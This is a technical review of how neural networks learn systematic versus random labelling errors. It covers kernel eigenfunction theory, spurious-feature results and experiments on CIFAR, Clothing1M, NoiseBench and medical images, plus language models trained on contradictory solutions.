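Every kernel has a set of patterns called eigenfunctions, each of which assigns a number to every input. If the labels matched one eigenfunction exactly, training would scale that pattern up without changing its shape, at a speed proportional to its eigenvalue λ. Any labelling is a sum of eigenfunctions, and training fits each component of the sum separately. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses a formula for this process in which a fraction e^(−λt) of each component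 remains unfitted at time t, where time is scaled so that the step size drops out.

In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) proved that ordinary gradient descent closely follows this law when a two-layer network is sufficiently wide and its starting weights are small. Each step of size η then multiplies the unfitted part of a component by about 1 − ηλ.

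The law is linear in the labels, so one can write the rater rule as g = f\* + (g − f\*) and follow the two parts separately. If aᵢ is the share of eigenfunction φᵢ in the true rule and eᵢ its share in the error, the output at time t is

Σ (1 − e^(−λᵢt)) · (aᵢ + eᵢ) · φᵢ.

Early learning occurs when the true rule consists mainly of fast components and the error mainly of slow ones.

Measurements by Arora and colleagues support this picture for random labels. For two classes of MNIST and two of CIFAR-10, they computed how strongly different labellings project onto the kernel's eigenvectors, the counterparts of eigenfunctions on a finite training set. The true labels lay largely along the eigenvectors that the network learns fastest, while random labels spread almost evenly over all of them. This explains the old observation that networks take longer to fit random labels than true ones.

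For example, if 1,000 of 10,000 examples with labels ±1 are labeled wrong, each wrong label differs from the true one by 2, so the squared size of the error is 4,000, compared with 10,000 for the true labels. If the errors are random flips, about 400 of the 4,000 lie along the true labels and only shrink the true rule by a fifth. The other 3,600 spread over 10,000 components, an average of 0.36 each. Even if the ten fastest components contain the whole true rule, these scattered errors add only about 3.6 to their squared size.

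The rater rule in the worked example has the same total of 4,000 but distributes it very differently. The error g − f\* is 2 on the mislabelled inputs and 0 elsewhere, and it splits into three perpendicular parts:

| Part of the error | Squared size for 10,000 examples | Speed in the linear model | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | 2,000 | κ²q | pushes every input with the trait towards +1 |
| −q·s | 400 | 1 | weakens the true rule by a fifth |
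| −s(b − q) | 1,600 | 0 | none, because the linear model cannot express it |

Half of the error lies in the single component b, and the strength and frequency of the trait determine how fast the model learns that component. When the raters reverse labels instead, the error is −2sb, which has no b component. A nonlinear network can eventually fit products such as sb, but two-layer networks behave almost like linear models at the very start of training, so in them a label-reversing error should appear later than an error that always assigns the same label.

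Errors can lie in fast components even when they don't involve a separate trait. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) compares wrong labels drawn at random from the other classes with wrong labels that are always the next class in the list. At a high error rate, accuracy on the 100-class image collection CIFAR-100 was 61.65% with the random errors and 33.39% with the consistent ones. The paper attributes the drop to a "coherent but incorrect gradient signal". The average of next-class errors depends only on the true class, so a network can express it with the features it needs for the true rule. Once more than half of the examples in a class have the next-class label, that label is also more common than the true one.

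### A cluster with mostly wrong labels

The same argument reverses the conclusion of one of the earlier proofs. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak studied inputs that form tight clusters. Their "signal subspace" is the set of label patterns that are constant on each cluster, and gradient descent fits these patterns quickly. They bound the network's distance from the true labels by twice the largest value of the label error after projection onto this subspace. The projection replaces each label's error with the average error in its cluster.

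Suppose a cluster contains 100 inputs whose true label is +1, but 80 of them are labeled −1. The average error is −1.6, so the bound is 3.2, which guarantees nothing because the two labels are only 2 apart.

Part of the proof gives a more definite answer for clusters of identical inputs. It shows that the distance between the outputs and the *given* labels, measured within the signal subspace, shrinks by at least a constant factor at every training step, whatever the fraction of wrong labels. Early learning therefore moves the output on the cluster toward the average given label, −0.6, and the network predicts the wrong class for all 100 inputs, including the 20 that were labelled correctly. The network can fit those 20 labels only by memorizing them, if at all.

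The theorem assumes clusters of roughly equal size, so it does not determine whether a network learns a common cluster before a rare one. For linear networks and inputs with Gaussian scatter around several centres, Lim and colleagues prove that directions associated with clusters containing more examples have larger eigenvalues. Features that separate two clusters with nearby centres have smaller eigenvalues, so the network learns them late. For example, suppose hairless cats are rare and labelled as dogs, and the network represents them much like other cats. It will at first classify them as cats, and will classify them as dogs only once it has learned to separate them from other cats.

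The scatter also affects the outcome at the end of training. Lim and colleagues show that a linear model trained to its optimum relies more on the larger clusters, but that this effect disappears when the scatter within clusters is very small. Suppose each direction in the worked example has random scatter with variance 0.5. If κ is 1, the average score on the mislabelled inputs ends at 0.29 − 0.53, or about −0.25, so the model predicts the true label for a typical mislabelled input however long it trains. If κ is 4, the average ends at about +0.33, and the model still ends up predicting the wrong label.

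### Architecture and the two rules

Nobody can list the eigenfunctions of a practical network by hand, but its design still gives some indication of which rules it learns easily. In *How Does a Neural Network's Architecture Impact Its Robustness to Noisy Labels?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020) turn this idea into a definition. They divide a network into modules and a function into matching steps, then count how many examples each module needs to learn its step to a given accuracy. They define alignment as the largest of these counts, so a smaller value means better alignment. The definition applies to both the true rule and the function that produces the wrong labels.

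They measure robustness by how useful the network's internal features are for prediction. After training the network on the noisy labels, they fit a linear model to those features using a small set of clean labels and test its predictions. They call the result predictive power. A network can have useful features even if its own outputs are often wrong.

One hypothesis is that a network better aligned with the true rule learns more predictive features. The theorem covers a special case in which the true rule f\* and the error rule g use the same features h(x), so that f\*(x) = r(h(x)) with r linear, and g(x) = r′(h(x)) with any r′. Class-conditional noise has this form because the wrong label depends only on the true class. In this case, if the network is well aligned with the true rule, there is a learning algorithm that produces features that predict the true label as well as features from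 clean data would.

The worked example also satisfies this condition, with h(x) = (s, b). However, the proof trains the modules one after another and uses the correct intermediate values h(x) as targets, which ordinary training on raters' labels does not have. The theorem also concerns the features rather than the network's predictions, and it does not describe the order of learning.

The experiments go further than the theorem. In one set, the inputs were graphs, meaning networks of connected nodes, and the task was to report the largest number attached to any node. For some randomly chosen graphs, Li, Zhang and colleagues replaced the answer with the largest number of connections of any node. They compared three architectures:

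- One ignored the connections between nodes, so it could not learn the rule behind the errors.
- Another took maxima over neighbouring nodes and over the whole graph, which suited the task.
- A third summed over neighbouring nodes, which suited the counting of connections.

At high noise rates, all three architectures had large test errors. Fitting a linear model to their features with clean labels reduced the error by a factor of about 10 for the first and 1,000 for the second. It hardly helped the third, because training on the wrong answers had damaged the features needed for the true rule.

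The other experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs with one pink pixel added. The true label was the position of the pixel, and the wrong labels were the original classes of the photographs, such as cat or truck. A fully connected network, which has separate weights for every pixel, needs far fewer examples to learn the pixel rule than a convolutional network does. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters across the whole image and are much better suited to recognizing objects. After both had fitted the training labels almost perfectly, their accuracy at locating the pixel in new images was as follows:

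| Labels taken from the photograph's class | Fully connected network | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 98.6% | 96.8% |
| 50% | 90.5% | 68.1% |
| 75% | 60.2% | 27.0% |
| 90% | 31.1% | 13.2% |

The 50% row is the most informative because each rule then accounts for about half of the labels. The fully connected network still followed the pixel rule much more often. Its better alignment with that rule is a likely reason, but the convolutional network also trained with an initial step size ten times as large, so the architecture may not explain the whole gap. These figures describe the end of training, so they show which rule each network retained, not which it learned first. The errors were also only partly systematic, since a rule determined each wrong label but the images that received one were chosen at random.

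### Spurious features, which networks learn early from correct labels

Most of the theory about misleading traits concerns correctly labelled data. A spurious feature accompanies a class in the training data but does not define it. For example, most photographs of waterbirds have water in the background. The bird's appearance is the core feature, meaning the one that defines the class. Theorists have analysed this problem for nonlinear networks, and their results for the first phase of training resemble those of the worked example.

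Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, study a two-layer network whose width and training set are both sufficiently large compared with the number of input dimensions. Early in training, they prove, the contribution of a spurious feature to the output grows in proportion to

t · (strength of the feature)² · (n₁ − n₂)/n,

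where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples with the feature in each of the two classes, and n is the total. In the worked example the trait's contribution starts as κ²qt, which has the same form, since the raters put every input with the trait into one class and (n₁ − n₂)/n is q. Under random flips n₁ and n₂ are equal on average, and the growth is zero. The theorem itself assumes that every example has the core feature of its labelled class, which is false for mislabelled examples, so the match supports the argument without proving it.

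A second theorem of Yang and colleagues describes a slightly later stage. If the spurious feature varies much less relative to its strength than the core feature does, and few examples lack the usual combination of the two, the output on typical examples depends almost entirely on the spurious feature, even though the core feature predicts the label better. Up to the second epoch, the output of a small convolutional network trained on coloured digits likewise depended almost exclusively on colour.

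*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it from the input. In the worked example, κ changes only availability. It determines which rule the linear model follows first, but without scatter the score on the mislabelled inputs ends at 0.2 for every κ. This agrees with the paper's proof that linear networks have no lasting preference for available features.

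They also prove that networks with ReLU units, a common nonlinear component, do have such a preference. In their experiments, a core feature indicated the label 90% of the time and a spurious one 85% of the time, but the spurious feature was 64 times as large in the input. Nonlinear networks relied on the spurious feature more than the best possible classifier would, and this over-reliance grew with depth. An image network likewise relied too much on the colour of the larger of two objects when the smaller object's colour predicted the label better. In practical networks, a conspicuous trait may therefore influence the final predictions as well as the early ones.

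Complexity matters in addition to size. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) used strings of ±1 bits, where each feature was a function of its own set of bits. In one series, each function was a parity, the product of all the bits in its set, which becomes much harder to learn as the set grows. For a spurious parity of s bits and a core parity of c bits, the first gradient is larger for the simpler one by a factor of order n^((c−s)/2), where n is the length of the string, multiplied by a term for how often the two features agree. With s = 4, c = 10 and n = 30, the factor is of order 27,000 before that term is included.

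Once the network has learned the spurious feature, it already fits most examples reasonably well, so the gradient towards the core feature is also weaker. Qiu and colleagues show that if the two features agree on a fraction λ of the examples, this gradient falls to 4λ(1 − λ) of its normal size, which is 36% for λ = 0.9.

The two phases, learning the spurious features and learning the core ones, can overlap, as they did when Qiu and colleagues replaced parities with staircase functions, which networks can build up from simpler terms. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) adds, from experiments on medical and other images, that spurious features harm accuracy on new data only if they are easier for the model than the core features. The same spurious feature can therefore be a serious problem for one architecture and nearly harmless for another.

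The comparison with rater errors holds only early in training. When the labels are correct, the core feature predicts all of them, including those that the spurious feature gets wrong. In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, networks given unlimited data eventually fitted the core function perfectly, even when the two features agreed on 99% of the examples. But when raters consistently mislabel inputs with a certain trait, the true rule doesn't match their labels. A model has to use the trait to fit them, so further training strengthens the error.

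On the disputed inputs, a model therefore first follows whichever rule it learns faster, the true rule or the rater rule. Their relative speed depends on the strength and frequency of the trait, the complexity of both rules and the architecture. For kernels and very wide networks, it can be calculated from the eigenvalues. Practical deep networks change their features as they train, so no comparable formula predicts which rule they learn first. Researchers have to measure the order instead.

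## Do networks learn rule-following errors early in controlled experiments?

Researchers can test which rule a network learns first by adding errors to correctly labelled data, so that they know exactly which labels are wrong. *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test of this kind. It considers classes made up of subclasses, as cats are made up of breeds. Noise is subclass-dominant when, in at least one subclass, the most common given label is not the true class. In one of the paper's examples, an inexperienced annotator may mistake the Sphynx, a hairless cat without whiskers, for a dog. The subclass here is the group of inputs that share the trait, and systematic error is the extreme case of subclass-dominant noise.

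### Landed aircraft labelled as automobiles

In their first test, Bai and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 airplanes into flying and landed ones and labelled every landed airplane "automobile". This made 2.7% of all labels wrong, including about 27% of airplane labels. They trained an ordinary image network for 100 epochs and recorded after each epoch how many of the landed airplanes it classified as automobiles.

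With random flips, this number stays low at first. With the landed aircraft, the network predicted the wrong labels early in training, and early stopping failed to separate them from the right ones. Bai and colleagues' explanation, which the theory also suggests, is that similar examples with the same label dominate the gradient, whether or not the label is right.

Backdoor attacks offer more evidence about how quickly networks learn rule-following errors. An attacker adds a small pattern to some of the training images and gives them all the same target label. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) reports that in the first few epochs, loss fell much faster on these images than on normal ones for all nine attacks it covers. *BackdoorBench* (2024) describes this as a common finding but notes that networks learned the images from one attack, BadNets, more slowly than normal ones.

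### Whales labelled as fish

A network that agrees with wrong labels on its training pictures could still have memorized them quickly. Testing it on new pictures rules this out, because it cannot have memorized those. For this test, Bai and colleagues built a larger data set, CIFAR20-SDN, from photographs sorted into 20 classes of five subclasses each. In every class, they chose one subclass and moved some or all of its labels to the next class. Whales, for example, are aquatic mammals but are labeled "fish". The network sees only the 20 class labels. If every picture in the chosen subclasses is mislabeled, 20% of all labels are wrong.

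They compared this with other kinds of noise at the same rate. The first column below shows the highest accuracy on new images at any point in training, so it assumes the best possible stopping time. For the second column, they kept the network's internal features and retrained only its last layer, using correct labels.

| Noise, 20% of labels | Network's own predictions | Last layer retrained on correct labels |
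|---|---|---|
| None | 85.17% | 85.28% |
| Random flips | 72.25% | 73.43% |
| Instance-dependent, no chosen subclass | 72.41% | 76.51% |
| Pair-flip (any member of a class, to the next class) | 73.39% | 78.77% |
| One whole subclass per class | 68.50% | 81.67% |

If a network classified four subclasses as accurately as the one trained on correct labels and always got the fifth wrong, it would score 0.8 × 85.17, or 68.1%, very close to the measured 68.50%. The network must therefore have classified nearly all new whales as fish, and no stopping time avoided this. The usual synthetic form of instance-dependent noise did no more harm than random flips, so dependence on the input is not enough to cause the extra damage.

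Bai and colleagues also varied the share of wrong labels within each chosen subclass from 0 to 100%. Early stopping worked in every class when the share was small, but the number of wrong labels the network fitted rose rapidly once the share passed one half, where the true label loses its majority. Early stopping did better in classes with little variety, such as trees and flowers, than in varied ones such as insects. It did badly where the mislabelled subclass resembled its new class, as whales resemble fish.

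The same threshold matters for remedies that build on early learning. Two well-known examples are ELR+, which keeps the network close to its early predictions, and DivideMix, which treats low-loss examples as correctly labeled. The table gives their accuracy on new images, along with that of NoiseCluster+, a method by Bai and colleagues.

| Wrong labels in each chosen subclass | Plain training | ELR+ | DivideMix | NoiseCluster+ |
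|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (12% of all labels) | 74.27% | 75.22% | 79.06% | 82.20% |
| 80% (16%) | 70.53% | 71.09% | 72.80% | 80.35% |
| 90% (18%) | 69.27% | 70.18% | 70.66% | 77.59% |
| 100% (20%) | 68.50% | 69.55% | 70.27% | 73.54% |

DivideMix still gains almost five points over plain training when 40% of the labels in a chosen subclass are right, but less than two when none are. About half of that smaller gain comes from MixUp, a standard technique that trains on blends of two images and their labels. ELR+ and DivideMix both use it, and MixUp alone scored 69.37% in the bottom row. At the end of training, DivideMix had kept most of the wrong labels out of its trusted examples in only three of the 20 classes.

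Better starting features did not help either. In self-supervised pretraining, a network first learns from images without labels, so labelling errors cannot affect it at that stage. Bai and colleagues pretrained networks with two such methods, then trained them on labels with 18% noise. The pretrained networks learned both correct and wrong labels faster. The method that produced better features also led to faster fitting of the wrong labels, and after a few epochs the gap between the two kinds of label was much smaller than in a network trained from scratch. A likely reason is that good features make whales easy to recognize as a group, so the network needs very little training to attach the wrong label to that group.

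### What the internal features keep

The noise in the last row of the first table did the most harm to the network's predictions but the least to its features. With the last layer retrained on correct labels, accuracy reached 81.67%, only 3.6 points below the result for correct data. The network had learned to label whales as fish, but whales still formed their own group in its second-to-last layer. Random flips damaged the features more, presumably because the network has to distort them to fit thousands of unrelated exceptions.

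NoiseCluster, the basic version of the method by Bai and colleagues, uses this grouping and needs no correct labels. Contrary to the usual advice, it stops training late, after 80 epochs. It then takes the features from the second-to-last layer and looks for separate clusters among the images that have the same label. It assumes that the largest cluster under each label is correct. It gives every image in a smaller cluster the label of the class whose examples lie closest to that cluster, and continues training on the corrected labels. Among the images labelled "fish", for example, the whales should form a small cluster near the other aquatic mammals. Results were stable when training stopped between epochs 50 and 100 but poor when it stopped at epoch 20, before the clusters had formed.

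Bai and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it may fail when mislabelled images are not clearly different from correctly labelled ones with the same label. It also depends on the mislabelled images being closer to their true class than to any other, which probably explains the drop from 80.35% to 73.54% as the share of wrong labels rises from 80% to 100%. When no whale has the right label, the method can place whales only by their similarity to seals, dolphins and the like. The labels cannot confirm these assumptions about similarity, which may not hold when annotators confuse whales with fish because the two look alike.

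Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data from Clothing1M, a collection of over a million clothing photographs from the internet, some of which have both a correct label and the original noisy one. In one cluster of leather jackets, 313 pictures had the wrong label and 23 had the right one. Selecting examples by early stopping kept the wrong labels and removed the 23 right ones, which raised the cluster's error rate from over 90% to nearly 100%. On the whole collection, NoiseCluster reached an accuracy of 75.51%, compared with 74.81% for ELR+ and 69.21% for plain training. Its advantage over ELR+ is small, as expected if only some of the errors are of this kind.

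### When the error affects a minority of cats

An older experiment shows what happens when some labels in a recognizable group are wrong but most are still correct. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, sorted CIFAR-10 into animals and objects and changed the label of 30% of the cats to "object". This made 3% of all labels wrong, about the same share as in the test with landed aircraft. They trained a large image network until it fitted every training label. The network classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects and other animals almost normally, although none of the training labels marked an animal as a cat.

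Memorizing single examples would not have this effect, because a look-up table with 1,500 exceptions gives the wrong answer only for those 1,500 cats. In the network, each exception also changes the predictions for similar images. Nakkiran and Bansal compare the network to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new image the label of the most similar training image. If 30% of the training cats have the label "object", then about 30% of new cats will have one of those mislabelled cats as their nearest neighbour and get the same label.

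They prove a result of this kind for nearest-neighbour classifiers and conjecture it for networks that fit their training labels perfectly. The conjecture applies to any division of the inputs that the network could learn from examples, such as into cats, dogs, trucks and other classes. Within each part, each label should be about as common among the network's predictions on new inputs as among the training labels. The condition that the network could learn the division matters, since a fully connected network, which cannot reliably tell cats from dogs, did not concentrate its errors on cats.

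The effect occurs late in training. When Nakkiran and Bansal stopped the network early, it did not reproduce the 30% error on the training cats or on new ones. In another of their runs, as a network fitted noisy labels, its errors on new images grew along with its errors on the training images.

The landed-aircraft and cat experiments used the same photographs and nearly the same number of wrong labels, but their outcomes differed. The network learned the aircraft errors, which covered a whole subgroup, early in training. Early stopping avoided the cat errors, which covered 30% of a group, and the network reproduced them on new images only after it had fitted them one by one. The comparison is loose because the tasks were not identical, but it agrees with the theory.

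Nakkiran and Bansal also labelled varying shares of airplanes as automobiles. The fully trained network's error rate on new airplanes rose roughly in proportion to the share mislabelled, whereas the best possible classifier's would jump at 50%. A majority vote among many networks restores something like that jump, because individual networks trained on different samples tend to misclassify different images, and the vote comes closer to the most common label for each kind of input. The vote removes the error when fewer than 50% of the labels are wrong, but should make it more uniform when more than 50% are.

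### Random and consistent errors at equal rates

Later experiments have confirmed that consistent errors can do much more harm than random ones, but have also shown conditions under which they do not. For example, *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* reports a large gap between random errors and next-class errors only at the highest error rate, 50%.

| Wrong labels | CIFAR-10, random class | CIFAR-10, next class | CIFAR-100, random class | CIFAR-100, next class |
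|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.30% | 94.17% | 78.96% | 75.54% |
| 9% | 95.11% | 94.15% | 77.33% | 75.83% |
| 23% | 90.18% | 91.28% | 67.68% | 74.05% |
| 33% | 89.19% | 87.99% | 63.71% | 62.44% |
| 50% | 85.35% | 40.72% | 61.65% | 33.39% |

The two columns for each collection should agree in the top row, where there are no errors, so differences of one to three points mean little. With up to a third of labels wrong, consistent errors did hardly more harm than random ones, and at 23% on CIFAR-100 they did less. Accuracy collapsed at 50%, where the true label and the next class's label are equally common. A network that chose between the two by chance would have about half its normal accuracy, which is roughly the result. The paper attributes the collapse to a coherent wrong gradient, but that gradient was also present at 33%, so the sudden drop is better explained by correct labels losing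 their majority.

Xu, James and Ryu (2026) tested more realistic errors in *From Theory to Decision Rule*. They used BiomedCLIP, a model trained on biomedical images and their captions, to label medical images for training a smaller network. For comparison, they randomly flipped the correct labels at BiomedCLIP's error rate. They measured the result by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

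In a test of cancer detection on microscope images of lymph nodes, 27.2% of the labels were wrong, whether the errors were random flips or BiomedCLIP's mistakes. The smaller network reached an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96 with random flips, but only 0.84 to 0.85 with BiomedCLIP's errors. It trained on 50,000 of these labels plus 10 to 1,000 labels from experts, and the number of expert labels hardly affected the result. Xu and colleagues also used correctly labelled images to decide when to stop training early, and the gap of about 0.1 remained. On photographs of skin lesions the gap was up to 0.195, partly because BiomedCLIP judged only whether a lesion was malignant, while the task had eight diagnoses.

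On chest X-rays the order was reversed. Training on BiomedCLIP's labels gave an AUC of about 0.62, compared with 0.58 to 0.60 for random flips. Each image has 15 yes-or-no labels, and most of the findings are rare. Suppose a finding is present in 100 of 10,000 X-rays. Flipping 28.3% of the labels at random leaves about 72 correct positives among some 2,800 false ones. Most X-rays with the finding are still labeled correctly, as are most without it, but the signal is very weak. BiomedCLIP judged only whether an X-ray looked abnormal, which is a crude but useful guide to most of the findings. For consolidation, a filling of the lung's air spaces, its labels gave an AUC of 0.752, against 0.534 for random flips. Consistent errors can therefore do less harm than random ones when the labels still contain information that random flips would obscure.

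Rule-following errors can also be nearly harmless when the model can undo the rule. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) studies reward models, which learn from ratings to score a language model's answers. In its experiments, a systematic shift of the ratings along their scale hardly affected performance on correct data, while random errors made it steadily worse. The model learns the thresholds between rating levels, and these moved with the shift. Such a shift differs from an error that a trait triggers because it changes the scale but not which answers the ratings favour.

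### Language models trained on contradictory answers

The best controlled comparison for language models is Krestnikov's *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026). He trained models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random. In the other, the wrong solutions to each type of problem all followed one false rule.

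Krestnikov added the probability of the correct solution to those of all the wrong solutions his procedure could have generated, then calculated the correct solution's share of the total. A model with no preference for correct solutions scores 50%. Comparing the correct solution with only one wrong solution would be misleading. If a random error can take twelve forms, a model that merely reproduces the frequencies in its training data gives the correct solution a probability of 1/2 and each wrong form about 1/24, which makes the correct solution about twelve times as likely as any one wrong form.

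In a model with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 59.0% with random errors. With the false rule it was 48.8%, or 49.3% when the correct and wrong solutions were equally long. Under the simpler comparison with a single wrong solution, the random-error share would have been 77.6%. Smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions on these problems, partly because the measure is biased downwards for them.

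The models' own answers differed more. The largest model solved 52.8% of new problems after training with random errors and 35.5% after training with the false rule. This gap can arise without a preference for the truth, because the model outputs its most probable answer. Random errors split their half of the probability among many forms, so the correct form outvotes each of them, as early-learning theory requires. The false rule has a single form that is as common as the correct one, so the correct form has no such advantage. Krestnikov also trained a small model on data in which the false rule was more common than the correct one. The model favoured the false rule in 72% of comparisons when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% when 80% were.

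In larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, he kept the set of possible wrong solutions fixed and varied how they were chosen for the training data. When the choice was random, the correct share was 54–57%. When the choice depended on one visible digit of the problem, a rule that a model can learn, the share fell to 43–45%. The models still gave the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong one selected by the digit, so they may have become less certain of the correct answer without adopting the false rule.

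In one exception, a single false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution left the correct share at 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter model. This suggests that a consistent error is not always as easy to learn as the truth, even when it is equally common. Krestnikov has no explanation for the result.

These experiments compare what language models have learned by the end of training. Unlike Bai and colleagues' work on images, they don't track which rule a model follows first, so the evidence that networks learn a consistent error early still comes mainly from image classifiers.

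## Do the mistakes of real annotators behave like random flips?

Experimenters chose nearly all the errors described so far. Those results show what networks can learn from wrong labels, but not what wrong labels look like in practice. To study real mistakes, researchers need examples that have both an annotator's label and a label they can trust.

*Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) analysed Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs from the internet. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) collected new labels for the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 training images from paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) mixed wrongly labelled pictures from the web into two clean image sets in chosen proportions. *NOISEBENCH* (Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov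 and Akbik, 2024) compared six sets of labels for the same news articles. The task was named-entity recognition, in which a model marks the names in a text as persons, organizations, locations or miscellaneous.

| Data | Source of the given labels | Wrong labels | Source of the correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing1M, 14 classes | Text around pictures on shopping sites | about 38% | Corrected labels for a subset of about 14,000 pictures |
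| CIFAR-10N, 10 classes | Three paid workers per image | 17–18% per worker | Original CIFAR-10 labels |
| CIFAR-100N, 100 classes | One paid worker per image | 40.2% | Original CIFAR-100 labels |
| Web versions of Mini-ImageNet (100 classes) and Stanford Cars (196 car models) | Google image search | 0–80%, set by the experimenters | Three to five people per web image, who judged whether its label was right |
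| NoiseBench, 5,885 sentences with 9,685 names | Experts, crowd workers, automatic methods and GPT-3.5 | 5.5–45.6% | A corrected edition of the original expert labels |

### Testing for class-conditional noise

If noise is class-conditional, even a classifier that recognizes every true class can do no better, when it predicts the *given* labels of new pictures, than to choose the most common given label for each class. Chen and colleagues turned this into a test. Let w_p be the share of pictures whose true class is p, and M_pq the probability that such a picture has the label q. Under class-conditional noise, the expected error on the given labels of new pictures is at least

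1 − Σ_p w_p · max_q M_pq.

For Clothing1M, they used the corrected subset and a published table of class confusions to estimate this minimum at 38.17%. They then trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, on 500,000 randomly chosen pictures with their given labels. On the remaining pictures, its predictions differed from the given labels only 16.05% of the time. With m remaining pictures, the probability that the measured error falls ε or more below the minimum by chance is at most e^(−2mε²), which here is less than 10^(−21250).

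That tiny probability is correct only if the estimated table is exact and the pictures are independent. Shops may post several photographs of one garment with the same caption, which would make the labels of new pictures easier to predict. Still, modest errors in the table could not produce a gap of 22 percentage points.

At most about 62% of the given labels are correct, yet the network matched 84% of them on pictures it had not trained on. It must therefore have predicted the wrong given label for at least 22% of the new pictures, which is at least 58% of the mislabeled ones. Unless near-duplicates explain many of these matches, most errors in Clothing1M follow patterns that a network can learn.

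Wei and colleagues reached the same conclusion about human labels with a different test. They divided the images of each true class into five clusters, using the features of a network trained on correct labels, and counted how often the workers chose each label in each cluster. If the noise were class-conditional, the label frequencies in the five clusters of a class would differ only by chance. In CIFAR-10N they differed far more than in simulated labels with the same overall rates of confusion between classes (p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶), and CIFAR-100N gave a similar result.

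So real errors depend on the input. Neither test shows how early a network learns them or whether the wrong label is in the majority for any kind of input.

### How soon networks fit real errors

The clearest measurements of speed come from NoiseBench, which has six sets of labels. For each set, Merdjanovska and colleagues made a simulated version in which words of each class had the same chance of each wrong label as in the original, but they picked the affected words at random. They trained XLM-RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on text in many languages, for 100 epochs on each set. After every epoch, they compared its predictions on the training text with both the given and the correct labels.

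With simulated errors, the model learned the correct labels first and memorized the errors later, as usual. With real errors, the predictions agreed better with the given labels from the first epoch on. The difference also appeared in a smaller model and in German text. A model with random starting weights also fitted crowd workers' errors early, so pretraining was not the cause.

Merdjanovska and colleagues call this immediate memorization, but they attribute it to patterns in the errors that a model can extract, which is closer to learning a rule the raters followed than to memorization. One epoch was about 150 training steps, so they could have missed an early-learning phase shorter than that.

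The next table shows how well the models marked names in new articles after ten epochs. Scores are in F1, which combines the share of marked names that are right with the share of true names that the model finds, on a scale of 0 to 100. A model trained on correct labels scored 94.0. The error rate of each set of real labels is 100 minus the F1 of those labels.

| Source of the errors | Error rate | Real errors | Simulated, same class confusions | Random flips |
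|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5.5% | 89.8 | 93.7 | 93.8 |
| Crowd workers, correct label used if any worker gave it | 15.3% | 86.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Crowd workers, majority vote | 36.6% | 70.5 | 72.4 | 88.4 |
| Matching with lists of known names | 31.3% | 70.8 | 74.5 | 90.0 |
| Vote among 16 rules, lists and models | 40.4% | 65.9 | 63.1 | 91.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.6% | 62.6 | 68.6 | 89.7 |

Real errors did more harm than class-matched ones in five of the six rows, although the simulated sets had slightly higher error rates. The exception is the vote among rules, lists and models, where real errors did 2.8 points less harm. In every row, real errors did more harm than random flips, by up to 27 points. Part of the damage came from names that had a wrong label in the training text. Models trained on real errors marked these names badly in new articles, while models trained on a small number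 of simulated errors marked them almost as well as correctly labelled names.

Stopping at the right time also helped little. Choosing the best epoch using the correct test labels raised the average score only from 77.2 to 77.8.

Human errors on images gave a similar but weaker result. Wei and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10N labels with synthetic labels that had the same class confusions. A ResNet-34 trained on the human labels more readily gave wrong answers with over 95% confidence. With one worker's labels, ordinary training reached 85.0% accuracy on new images, against 91.0% with the synthetic labels. On CIFAR-100N the difference was only 1.2 points.

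### Web labels, which do less harm than random flips

Jiang and colleagues found the opposite effect on accuracy with web labels. They searched Google for pictures of each class, asked people whether each label was right, and replaced part of the original training images with the wrongly labelled pictures. For comparison, they flipped the same share of the original labels at random. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images when 40% of the training labels were wrong. Each cell gives the highest accuracy during training, then the accuracy at the end.

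| Data and starting point | Random flips | Web labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 56.9% / 43.5% | 64.5% / 54.7% |
| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained network | 81.6% / 61.0% | 80.7% / 74.0% |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 40.4% / 37.2% | 77.4% / 76.9% |
| Stanford Cars, pretrained network | 69.3% / 56.8% | 82.2% / 81.4% |

Final accuracy was higher with web labels in all four cases, and it fell less from its peak, hardly at all on the cars. The pattern was the same when the correctly labelled training pictures also came from the web, so mixing two sources of images does not explain it.

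Jiang and colleagues conclude that networks may not learn the correct patterns first when the errors come from the web. Test accuracy alone cannot show whether this is true, because a missing peak could mean that the network learned the errors from the start or that it fitted them later without harming its other predictions. A small fall after the peak is not a reliable sign of early-learned errors either, since a network trained from scratch on the cars with random flips also lost only three points after its peak.

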